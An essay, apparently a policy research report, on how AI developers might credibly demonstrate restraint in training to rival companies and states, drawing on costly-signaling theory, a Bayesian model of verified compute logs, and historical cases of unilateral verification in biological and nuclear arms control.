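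Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct affects it. Combining these differences gives four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does its later conduct matter? | Possible example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Installing verification equipment |
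| Installment | Later | No | Running that equipment for years |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Promising customers and the public to stay under a training limit |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Leaving a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the limit |

These theories mostly concern threats, whereas a developer wants to demonstrate restraint. Patell and Guest argue that this difference matters a great deal when AI might bring overwhelming power. A hostile state would gain even more than a restrained one from calming its adversaries, because it could finish its project undisturbed and then use it against them. It would therefore accept any sunk or installment cost that a restrained state would.

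The same reasoning applies to a developer. Let *B*₁ be what an honest developer gains if its rival believes it, and *C*₁ what it pays to produce the evidence. Let *B*₂ and *C*₂ be the same quantities for a hostile developer. The evidence separates the two only if

*B*₁ > *C*₁ and *B*₂ < *C*₂

If *B*₂ is larger than *B*₁, as Patell and Guest's argument implies, *C*₂ has to be larger still. Buying more expensive equipment doesn't help, because it raises both costs. A cost that falls only on the hostile developer does help, such as the cost of disguising its training, buying chips from smugglers, breaking into sealed hardware or keeping engineers quiet. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested, for example, slowed training by 28–69%, and an honest developer has no reason to use them.

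Georgetown University's CSET lists sustained verification and accounting for AI chips among the installment costs, a category that describes how a developer would bear the cost of these measures. If they were credible only because they were costly, Patell and Guest's argument implies that they would offer almost no reassurance. They can offer much more because a hostile developer would find it harder than an honest one to produce the same readings.

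Tying hands can also separate the two, since only a developer that breaks its word is penalized. Patell and Guest doubt that the penalty would be large enough for a state. Its voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if their own country benefited, and a state with overwhelming power might stop caring what other states thought of it. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as placing assets in escrow, which don't depend on anyone's willingness to punish. But the deposit would have to be worth more than what the state could gain by breaking its promise, and such arrangements have little precedent.

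Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find the four kinds of signal. Reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while sunk, installment and tied-hands costs did so only when they were high. This is mildly encouraging for a developer that can't take on high costs, although nobody seems to have tried a deposit of this kind in AI.

### How much should a clean log change a rival's mind?

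Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is covertly training a dangerous model. The developer releases a log from its declared chips, and a classifier finds no hidden training in it. Bayes' rule gives the rival's new estimate. If *p* is its earlier suspicion, *m* is the chance that a covert developer would have a clean log, and *a* is the chance that an honest developer would set off a false alarm, then

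P(covert, given a clean log) = *pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

The example below does not describe a real developer. The 20% is arbitrary. The other rates come from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which detected 98.9% of training in their main test and 43% under the most effective disguise. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. The example applies each rate once to a whole log.

| What the rival assumes | Chance that a covert developer's log is clean | Suspicion after a clean log |
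|---|---|---|
| The classifier catches 98.9% of covert training | 1.1% | About 0.3% |
| It catches 43% | 57% | About 13% |
| Half of covert projects would run entirely on other chips, and it catches 98.9% of the rest | About 51% | About 12% |
| The developer can forge logs freely | 100% | About 20% |

For the top row, the calculation is

0.2 × 0.011 / (0.2 × 0.011 + 0.8 × 0.9694) ≈ 0.003

In the bottom row, the log has no value as evidence. The exact figure is slightly above 20%, because honest developers sometimes set off false alarms and a forger would never set off any alarm.

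A better classifier would hardly help in the third row. Even one that caught every covert run on the declared chips would leave the rival's suspicion at about 11%. The developer would reassure the rival more by accounting for more of its own chips.

The result also depends on how suspicious the rival was to begin with, so the same log could satisfy a mildly worried rival but not a very worried one. A rival that began with 60% suspicion would end at about 2% under the assumption in the top row, but at about 44% under the one in the third.

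An honest developer also takes a risk by releasing the log. The classifier has a 3.06% chance of raising a false alarm, and a false alarm would raise the rival's suspicion from 20% to about 89% if the rival believed that the classifier caught 98.9% of covert training. A developer acting alone might check the log first and release it only if it was clean. A rival that suspected this would discount clean logs, so the developer would do better to commit to a release schedule in advance.

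Repeated releases can make weak evidence stronger. Suppose the classifier catches 43% of covert training in each monthly log and the months are independent. Six clean logs in a row would reduce the rival's suspicion from 20% to about 1%, though an honest developer would have a 17% chance of at least one false alarm in those six months. In practice, the months probably wouldn't be independent, because a disguise that worked one month would probably work the next.

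### How large should the first step be?

The Bayesian example treats a log as a measurement, but a rival can also learn from the risk a developer takes by choosing to offer it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built his theory of reassurance around such risks. The central result of his *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

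*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a version of his model with simple payoffs. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile.

| Player's type and choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Benign, defects | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile, cooperates | 1 | −1 |
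| Hostile, defects | 2 | 0 |

A hostile player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. A benign player prefers cooperation but fears being exploited. In a single round where benign players cooperate and hostile ones defect, a benign player expects a payoff of 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from defecting, where *t* is the probability it assigns to the other player being benign. It should therefore cooperate only if *t* is more than one half.

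Kydd's players can do better because they meet twice. The payoffs in the first round are the same as in the second but multiplied by a factor α, which sets how much is at stake. After the first round, each player revises its estimate of the other. With the payoffs in the table and *t* below one half, cooperation in the first round clearly identifies a benign player if

2*t* < α < 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

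If α is below this range, a hostile player would gain by cooperating in the first round and defecting in the second, when more is at stake. If α is above it, a benign player would be too afraid to cooperate. The range exists whenever there is any trust, which is why Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a way to reassure each other. But it can become very narrow. α can be anywhere from about 0.67 to 2 when *t* is one third, but only from 0.2 to 0.25 when *t* is one tenth.

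Publishing a loss curve is probably too small a step for an AI developer, because a hostile developer could do the same. Handing over the weights is too large a step, because even a benign developer would refuse. Letting a verifier rerun randomly chosen parts of a real training run might fall in between, if the developer could keep the contents secret. Nobody knows the payoffs well enough to calculate the right step, and there is little room for error when the rival is very suspicious. The model also assumes both sides move at the same time. If the rival offers nothing, the developer may reveal something about itself while learning little about the rival.

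In 1961 the psychologist Charles Osgood suggested to Tocsin, a Harvard group concerned with disarmament, that stopping the arms race might mean using its own patterns and psychology, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). His plan, known as GRIT, was an arms race in reverse. One side would take various conciliatory steps without waiting for an agreement, and accept more risk only as its opponent responded.

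Osgood's plan protects the side that moves first because its early steps carry little risk. The drawback, in Kydd's model, is that a hostile state would take those steps too, so they reveal little about the first mover's intentions. Combining the two ideas works best if the steps grow quickly enough to become informative before the rival loses interest.

### Do people respond as the model predicts?

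Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model at Purdue University with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The experimenters told each player that the other had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being benign. They also varied the first-round stakes from one fifth to twice the second-round stakes. Between the rounds, the players guessed each other's type and reported how confident they were.

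Cooperation did become more informative as the stakes rose. Benign players accounted for less than 60% of first-round cooperation at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

They still cooperated much less often than the model predicts. When the chance of meeting a benign player was one third, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to reach mutual cooperation in the second round, even with intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes conclude that low initial trust is an obstacle to cooperation, contrary to Kydd's claim that benign players can overcome any amount of mistrust.

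The experiment was also an easy test, because Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation and every player knew the exact payoffs and probabilities. Government officials know neither, though they have more experience than undergraduates and can take advice. The results are some evidence that a well-chosen gesture helps but is not enough.

In two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, *Price of Peace* (2020) found that costly signals were most likely to change the minds of Americans who needed reassurance least, so the signals increased disagreement. Officials may behave differently from the public, but *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* makes a similar argument about them. Distrust can lead policymakers to dismiss an opponent's cooperative proposals, and domestic politics often gives leaders a reason to encourage distrust of a foreign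 enemy. A rival like that would treat a clean log with suspicion and look for reasons to think that someone had forged it.

### What does a developer give away?

Evidence can also harm the developer that releases it. The exposure depends heavily on the method.

| Evidence | What it could give away |
|---|---|
| Published hashes | When the developer reached certain points in its work, but not what the work contained |
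| Activity logs | The size, timing and location of training runs, and how efficiently the chips work |
| Reruns | Code, data and weights, to whoever controls the machines that repeat the work |
| Network taps and inspectors | The layout and routines of a site, and a possible way into it |

**Trade secrets** matter most to a developer that is ahead. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a leading state may refuse to cooperate even on safety because its rival could learn enough to catch up. Companies have the same worry. Even a log without code or data could show a competitor how much computing power a new model took to train, and whether some technique had suddenly made training cheaper.

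Any equipment or people that the rival sends create **new routes for attackers**. Bucknall and colleagues mention the risk that one side puts a backdoor into jointly developed infrastructure. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, for example if a device that monitors chips can also shut them down. They suggest vetting the devices extensively and requiring several parties to approve any use of such controls.

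If states sabotage one another's AI projects, as the theory of MAIM predicts, published logs could affect which sites a rival targets. A trustworthy log could protect a site that only runs models for customers by showing that it isn't training a new one. But if the developer published logs from all its sites, they would also reveal which one was training the next model and roughly when the run would finish. The developer could protect the run by delaying publication until it was over, but a rival worried about a sudden breakthrough would then get its reassurance too late.

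Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping to a deal, but not so much that the other side could use the information against it. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and the states keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

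Vaynman and Volpe's work on dual-use technology helps explain why AI is a difficult case. They consider how closely a technology's military and civilian uses resemble each other, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. When a technology is deeply integrated, inspectors are more likely to see unrelated secrets.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) explains that the broad abilities of current models make it cheaper to turn a civilian model to military use, so a state's reasons for building one are hard to discern. A thorough inspection of a data centre could also expose thousands of customers and the developer's own research, because a single site may serve them all.

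The technical methods are partly an attempt to escape Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. If zero-knowledge proofs worked for full training runs, they would make the trade-off much milder for claims about computation, but even a perfectly private proof that a run took place would reveal that the developer is training something large. The methods that protect secrets best are also generally the furthest from use.

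### Is it a mistake to go first?

The case against going first comes partly from offensive realism, which holds that states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions and must prepare for the worst. Yoder and Haynes describe offensive realists as thinking that useful signals hardly ever exist, because a cooperative step is too dangerous even for a benign state when states feel threatened, and a hostile state will take the same step to lull its victim when they feel safe. On this view, a state that holds back alone risks exploitation and gains nothing it can rely on.

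Kydd's model shows that this does not follow for perfectly rational states, since there is always some step that only a benign state would take. The experiments suggest that realists may still be partly right about how people behave. Baker and colleagues report behaviour that a realist would expect: lawmakers in both the United States and China seem to have retreated from more ambitious AI regulation because each country feared falling behind the other.

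A second objection, specific to companies, is that they will not disclose much on their own. Brundage notes that rules requiring every company to share certain information would spare each one the commercial risk of doing so alone. Without such rules, the more a company reveals, the more it helps its competitors. A developer that has already shared its evidence also has less to offer in later negotiations.

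The realist objection and the standard objection to slowing down alone are both weaker against a developer that keeps training and only offers proof. The objection about secrets still applies, but it is stronger against inspectors and reruns than against hashes.

The best argument for going first may be that somebody has to build the tools. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes that test verification methods to include voluntary commitments by companies. They argue that such efforts will determine whether states that later consider verification have a few immature options or many well-tested ones. Brundage also wants high-profile pilots, starting with companies, because he thinks militaries need firmer foundations before they can test each other's systems. A developer that runs a pilot this year helps create an option that its government might want in three years, even if the rival ignores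 the results.

Research on verification may be relatively safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues compared several areas of AI safety research and found that verification mechanisms were among the better suited to cooperation between rivals. They add that a country with a technological lead may share part of its technology unilaterally when that serves its interests. A developer could likewise publish the design of a monitoring tool without publishing any readings from its own chips.

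Early disclosure could also lead rivals to become more suspicious of developers that publish nothing. Suppose again that 20% of developers are covert. If almost nobody publishes logs, a rival learns almost nothing from one developer's failure to publish, and its suspicion stays at about 20%. Now suppose that 80% of honest developers publish but only 20% of covert ones do. A developer that publishes nothing would then have a 50% chance of being covert. These figures are invented, but they show how a norm of disclosure could put pressure on developers that never agreed to it. The first few developers to disclose would get little of this benefit themselves.

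The other argument is that rivals already act without agreements when they escalate. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a discussion of strategies like Osgood's, quotes the view that the nuclear arms race was itself a series of unilateral acts. Neither side waited for an agreement before building more missiles, so it seems odd to insist on one before either takes any step to reduce their arsenals. The arms race shows that unilateral acts can influence an opponent, but conciliatory ones may not work as well as threatening ones, because trust may be much harder to create than fear.

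A step-by-step exchange answers some of the objections on both sides. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends a series of limited agreements in which each side can test the other's good faith without risking much. Hashes suit such an exchange particularly well because a developer can publish them now, revealing little, and choose which records to open later if the rival responds.

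Going first therefore looks sensible for commitments, tools and small pilots, but much less sensible for anything that exposes model weights or the location of a current training run. A developer that has already taken the low-risk steps would have good reason to wait for a rival to respond before taking the riskier ones.

### Can a convinced rival still race?

A change in a rival's beliefs changes what it does only if the change crosses some threshold. Suppose a developer's covert project would do 100 units of harm to a rival state, and sabotage would certainly stop it but would do the rival 15 units of harm through retaliation and damaged relations. Sabotage makes sense only if the rival's suspicion is above 15%. In the earlier example, a clean log that lowered suspicion from 20% to 13% would be enough to prevent sabotage. If sabotage did the rival only 5 units of harm, the log would have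 to lower suspicion below 5%, which happens only under the assumption in the top row.

Patell and Guest believe this is why imperfect evidence can matter. They add that a rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs reassurance only until then.

Many reasons to race, however, do not depend on suspicion. A rival company that fully believed a developer's evidence would still want to release a better product. A state might want powerful AI for its economy or its army regardless of what anyone else was doing. In Kydd's model, a hostile player defects even when it is sure that the other player will cooperate. Proof of the developer's restraint lets such a rival push ahead with less fear.

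The evidence might even lead the rival to speed up. A verified record of an enormous training run would rule out fraud, but it would also confirm the run's size. A rival that had assumed the developer was further behind would learn that it was wrong.

Brundage has a narrower hope, that proof of caution will make competitors more careful. This could happen even if nobody slows down overall, since a company that no longer fears a rushed release from its competitor might spend another month on safety tests. But the company would need evidence of its competitor's precautions, and chips can supply only part of that. Brundage also accepts that some militaries will choose not to look benign, because they want to frighten an adversary or keep options that reassurance would require them to give up.

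A rival that is convinced of a developer's present restraint may still keep its own programme going as insurance, because the developer's power or aims may change later. Patell and Guest call these the power shift and type shift problems.

A continuous stream of evidence would help the rival guard against a change in the developer's aims, because the rival would notice if the developer cut it off. It would help less against a sudden change in power. A rival that needed two years to build a comparable system and had only three months' warning would still have a reason to start now.

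### Rival companies and rival states

A competing company mainly wants to know whether the developer is cutting corners or planning something unexpected. It can respond by changing its own schedule, prices or safety tests. If both companies are in the same country, they may share suppliers, cloud companies and outside assessors, which gives them several ways to check a claim. A company caught lying could also lose customers and staff, so its promises are somewhat more credible than those of a state that expects to become powerful enough to ignore disapproval.

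The competing company is also the rival best placed to profit from a leaked secret, since it could use a new training method almost immediately. So a developer may be least willing to show its evidence to the rival most likely to believe it. Outside assessors can ease this problem by reading the evidence and publishing only their conclusions, as METR has done at Anthropic.

A rival state has wider fears and can respond more drastically. It may think its survival is at stake and may not care who owns the model. Patell and Guest note that the US government gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million to supply AI for military uses. A rival state that knows this could accept all of OpenAI's evidence about a training run and still worry about what the Pentagon would do with the model.

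Governments can therefore weaken or strengthen a company's evidence. CSET notes that compatible messages from public and private leaders can make commitments on AI more credible, but that companies' interests may conflict with those of their home country. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) presents a model in which states can reassure each other simply by maintaining a cooperative public stance. If the model is right, a foreign government would find a company's logs more convincing if the company's own government also talked about AI cooperatively, and less convincing if it talked about dominating adversaries.

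A competing company and a state would also use different numbers in the Bayesian example. Suppose the developer's suppliers and cloud companies had confirmed its list of chips, and the rival trusted the log. A competing company might reasonably ignore the chance of a large project elsewhere and lower its suspicion from 20% to about 0.3%. A state would also have to consider secret government sites. If it thought half of covert projects would run at such sites, the same log would lower its suspicion only to about 12%.

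## What happened when states offered proof before their rivals did?

Three governments have volunteered evidence about some of their most dangerous weapons before any rival offered something comparable. The United States did so with biological weapons, the Soviet Union with nuclear testing, and South Africa with a small nuclear arsenal it had already dismantled. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Brundage and Amodo both cite as an inspiration for AI verification, was reciprocal from the start. The United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions.

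### The United States gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and keep only defensive research. His advisers expected people to doubt it. According to declassified papers in Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), science adviser Lee DuBridge warned in October of a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". In December he asked for good publicity for the destruction of the stocks, so that the world would keep believing in the new policy.

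Outsiders could check the destruction itself. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that American and foreign journalists watched the disposal. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four officials to former weapons laboratories that the US government was converting to cancer research. The conversion had hardly begun, so they saw the building much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky later complained about the "superficiality" of the visit.

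He had a point, because visitors to an empty laboratory learn nothing about other laboratories. According to Zilinskas, the Soviets suspected that the Americans had closed their military sites and moved the work to universities and companies. Nixon's order also allowed research on offensive uses where defence required it, and some of the research stayed secret. Even a visitor with full access might have struggled to tell permitted from forbidden work.

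The destruction was also incomplete. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. That is about a thousandth of the 220 pounds the Army had listed for destruction, but Wampler writes that the CIA's entire stock could have sickened or killed millions of people.

Meanwhile, other American agencies were telling the Soviet Union that the renunciation was false. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes a campaign that the FBI and the Army had run since 1965 to mislead Soviet intelligence about chemical and biological research. After November 1969, they used a double agent to report that the United States still had a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped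 by the middle of that year.

At the end of 1971, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme. In April 1972 they signed a treaty banning such weapons, and they broke it for two decades. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 facilities.

Historians are unsure how much the American deception contributed to the Soviet programme. A history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggests that the deception may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax programme. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since the deception might have affected how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it had a programme.

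Zilinskas gives several causes that had little to do with whether the Americans had really stopped. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering and found that the government would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. The General Staff thought the overall military balance favoured the United States and also worried about China.

Zilinskas also thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over. Their agencies never found a hidden American programme. Yet KGB officers kept telling scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were developing biological weapons. Good evidence may therefore fail to change a rival's policy because the people who receive it have reasons not to pass it on.

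Nixon's renunciation probably helped bring about the treaty, since he endorsed the British draft at the same time. But the final text left out the draft's provisions for on-site verification, so neither side gained a way to check the other.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same, but the United States kept testing. These tests were underground. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Soviet negotiator's recollection, explains that a 1963 treaty had left underground explosions of any size legal.

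Seismometers can detect an underground explosion from far away, but small explosions are harder to detect and to tell apart from earthquakes. Instruments close to a test site make both easier. On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that by mid-July, American scientists had installed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

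NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes plans for permanent instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep. NRDC expected them to detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons of TNT, tens of thousands of times smaller than the 150,000-ton limit on tests that the two governments had agreed to in 1974.

The Americans brought their own instruments, so their evidence was much harder to fake than a Soviet announcement. But the stations surrounded only one test site. On 1 August 1986, a tremor occurred near another, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Smith, in *Geosciences*, reports that data from the surrounding region could not show whether it was a test. Recordings from distant stations eventually showed it was an earthquake.

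NRDC wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, while the Reagan administration wanted better measurements of large tests so that it could ratify the 1974 limit. The administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada unless they also watched an American test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred measuring device. The Soviet side did not accept. As of November 1986, Americans were recording in Kazakhstan, but Soviet scientists still could not visit the Nevada sites.

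Some members of Congress were more receptive. According to NRDC, moderates including Les Aspin thought the project might signal a significant change in the Soviet attitude to verification. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests during 1987, the first time it had backed a binding moratorium. Negotiators dropped the measure in talks with the Senate. NRDC had an interest in taking credit for the vote, but the timing makes it plausible that the project had some influence.

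Before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the American team was told to switch off its equipment for at least three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. The stations could therefore help confirm that the site was quiet, but could not measure that test. The order to switch off also warned the Americans that a test was coming.

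The scientists carried on after the moratorium ended. In September 1987 they set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to test how well the stations worked. In April 1988 a similar experiment took place in the United States, using 10 tons of TNT under Nevada's Black Rock Desert.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The 1974 agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, was still unratified in 1987 because the two governments disagreed about how to verify a test's yield, the energy it released. Seismologists can estimate yield from a distance, but the strength of seismic waves also depends on the local rock. CORRTEX uses a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. This method is more direct, but it requires foreigners to install equipment right beside a secret weapon.

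The two governments agreed at their December 1987 summit to try out the measurements together. Teams from both sides measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side could compare its methods with the other's at both sites. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the experiment made ratification possible in 1990.

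By the day of the second test, the Reagan administration had preferred the CORRTEX method for at least two years, so the two sides did not simply discover the best method through the experiments and adopt it. A White House statement from that day in the Reagan Library (1988) declared that the experiments had demonstrated "the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX, our preferred method". The Soviet government gained experience of the method on its own territory and received the same access in Nevada in return.

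Participants remember the personal contact as at least equally important. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, considered talking with American nuclear physicists the main result. Many of these scientists went on to work together, so their recollections may be more favorable than those of colleagues who stayed at home.

Both sides knew exactly when and where the experiment's underground explosions would happen. This makes the experiment less relevant to hidden AI projects than Brundage's description of it, as a test of whether such explosions could be detected, suggests. The closest equivalent in AI would be for two developers to measure each other's declared training runs. They could learn a lot about their instruments, but not whether they could find an undeclared run.

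Amodo also mentions Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear explosions. Vela is the better model for finding what a rival hides, and the United States could begin it without Soviet consent.

### South Africa opens its records

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and the uranium core for a seventh when its government decided in November 1989 to stop. It dismantled them in secret, returned the uranium to its Atomic Energy Corporation, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material without mentioning that some of the material had come from bombs.

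Inspectors began work that November, checking an inventory that did not include the nuclear material's history. In September 1992 they reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, although there was a small discrepancy in the quantities of uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb.

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the weapons. South African History Online attributes the disclosure to mounting international scrutiny, so it was not entirely spontaneous. The former inspectors von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos write that the news complicated their mission, and the agency added nuclear weapons specialists to the team. The treaty already entitled the agency to check nuclear material, but South Africa also invited it to examine the whole weapons programme.

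The agency's main tool was a balance sheet. An enrichment plant sorts uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and waste with less, but it cannot create any. So, for the plant's whole life,

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

If the declared product is too small to balance the equation, the missing uranium-235 could be in a hidden bomb. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how inspectors went through many thousands of operating records, including shutdown records, from the plant that had made the bomb material. They reduced the discrepancy to a size that normal measurement uncertainty could explain. They also worked out how much the plant could have produced, which agreed with the declaration. Stumpf (1995), of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, calls this work the "completeness investigation".

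The inspectors had other evidence to compare with the balance. They interviewed the programme's principal staff and visited every site they asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed. They matched identification numbers on surviving weapon parts to logbooks. In July 1993 they watched as two test shafts in the Kalahari desert were plugged with sand and reinforced concrete.

The records still had gaps. De Klerk had ordered the programme's documents destroyed a week before his speech, and most of the classified ones were gone by the time he gave it. Nobody had recorded how the first device's parts were dismantled, or how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into experiments. The IAEA therefore reported cautiously that its findings were "consistent with the declared scope" of the programme and that it had no information suggesting undeclared facilities. In August 1994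 it confirmed that it had verified the dismantling of all seven devices.

Destroying the documents was defensible because weapon designs could help someone else build a bomb. The inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining drawings of sensitive parts, and destroying the archive records after three months. An AI developer that abandoned a dangerous model would face a similar choice. Deleting the weights and data would make the model harder to steal but also remove the best evidence of what it had been.

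North Korea, then in its own dispute with the IAEA, used South Africa's disclosure to attack the agency for having missed the weapons, according to India Environment Portal's *US, IAEA flayed for double standards*. South Africa had no nuclear rival that might have copied it, so the case is better evidence about how to make a claim credible than about whether rivals respond.

### What made the evidence credible?

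| Case | Independent measurements | Records and people | What might have stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| American renunciation | None that the Soviet Union controlled | Journalists at the disposal, and one Soviet visit to former laboratories | Work in universities, companies or intelligence agencies |
| Soviet moratorium | American seismometers near one test site | Daily work with Soviet seismologists | Very small tests at other sites |
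| Joint Verification Experiment | Both sides' instruments at both explosions | Weapons scientists from both sides | Any other test |
| South Africa | The IAEA's checks on nuclear material | Thousands of records, and interviews with principal staff | Material within the error of the balance |

South Africa offered the most convincing evidence because inspectors could check each kind against the others. A forger would have had to make years of operating records agree with the uranium still in storage and with what the staff remembered. Records can also be useful long after the event. *Historic Soviet nuclear test site offers insights* (2008) describes how seismologists compared their old estimates of Soviet tests with official figures published later. A developer that publishes hashes during training and keeps the underlying records makes a similar comparison possible later.

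A change of policy made some of the claims more plausible. By the time South Africa revealed its weapons, it had spent more than three years dismantling the programme and had joined a treaty that exposed it to inspection. De Klerk's admission was also embarrassing, and a government that wanted to keep a secret arsenal would have had little reason to reveal that it had ever built one.

The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev shows the danger of reading too much into such a change. In November 1986, while American seismometers were running in Kazakhstan, the Politburo was discussing the country's illegal biological weapons programme. Leitenberg finds that Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it to American and British leaders. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated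 the cover-up.

Gorbachev may well have been sincere about nuclear testing, but an American who took the seismic stations as a sign of general honesty would have been badly wrong. Likewise, a rival should be careful about treating a developer's openness about one training run as evidence about its other projects.

Instruments had not exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, but in 1989 the director of one of its main facilities defected to Britain and described the work. American and British officials then confronted the Soviet government.

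### Did openness achieve anything without imitation?

None of the offers led the main rival to reciprocate immediately. The Soviet Union expanded its biological programme, and the United States continued its nuclear tests throughout the moratorium.

Most of all, the seismic stations changed what people thought was practical. Before 1986, no Western team had operated instruments beside a Soviet test site. Within two months of the agreement one was doing so, and the recordings later helped Americans estimate the yields of Soviet tests more accurately. Amramina and Pilipenko say in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project") that the project also helped show that Americans were wrong to accuse the Soviets of testing above the 1974 limit, and that this got stalled negotiations moving.

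The White House instead described the Joint Verification Experiment as an American initiative. Some evidence supports this account. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX in April 1986, before NRDC signed its agreement. The experiment also tested the device the administration wanted, while the private project had relied on seismometers. The private project's stations probably made it easier for Soviet officials to accept American equipment at a test site, but they were one influence among several, and Gorbachev's wider change of policy may have led to both the stations and the experiment.

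Restraint on nuclear testing eventually spread. By 2007, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan were observing a moratorium, even though the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 had not entered into force. Governments can evidently hold back in parallel without a binding agreement. It is hard to credit the Soviet pause of 1985 for this, because the Cold War ended in between.

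The seismic project supports the case for early pilots, but an AI developer's rival probably won't respond within months.

### Where does the comparison with computing fail?

A nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth whether or not anyone declares it. When the American team switched off its seismometers in 1987, stations in other countries could still record the Soviet test. If an AI developer stopped sharing its activity logs, a rival would have no comparable way to monitor the developer's training from abroad.

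Uranium production also leaves lasting evidence. Inspectors in South Africa could reconstruct more than a decade of production because the amounts going in and out of the plant had to balance. No physical law determines how much training a data centre must do with the electricity it uses. Once a computation is over, the chips hold no lasting trace of it, so inspectors would need records that someone had kept.

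Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied. When South Africa melted down its bomb cores and put the metal under inspection, that metal was no longer in a bomb, but a developer could delete a model's weights in front of witnesses and still have another copy. Amodo lists proof of secure erasure among the tools that verification may need, but such a proof covers only the memory it checks.

Most importantly, a nuclear yield is close to what the treaty was meant to limit, whereas a computation does not reveal its purpose. AI therefore looks more like biological weapons, whose equipment also has peaceful uses, than like nuclear ones. Work on biological weapons can also be dangerous on a small scale and is easy to move into ordinary institutions. The American renunciation is probably the most relevant of the four cases for these reasons, and it is the one in which the evidence persuaded the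 rival least.

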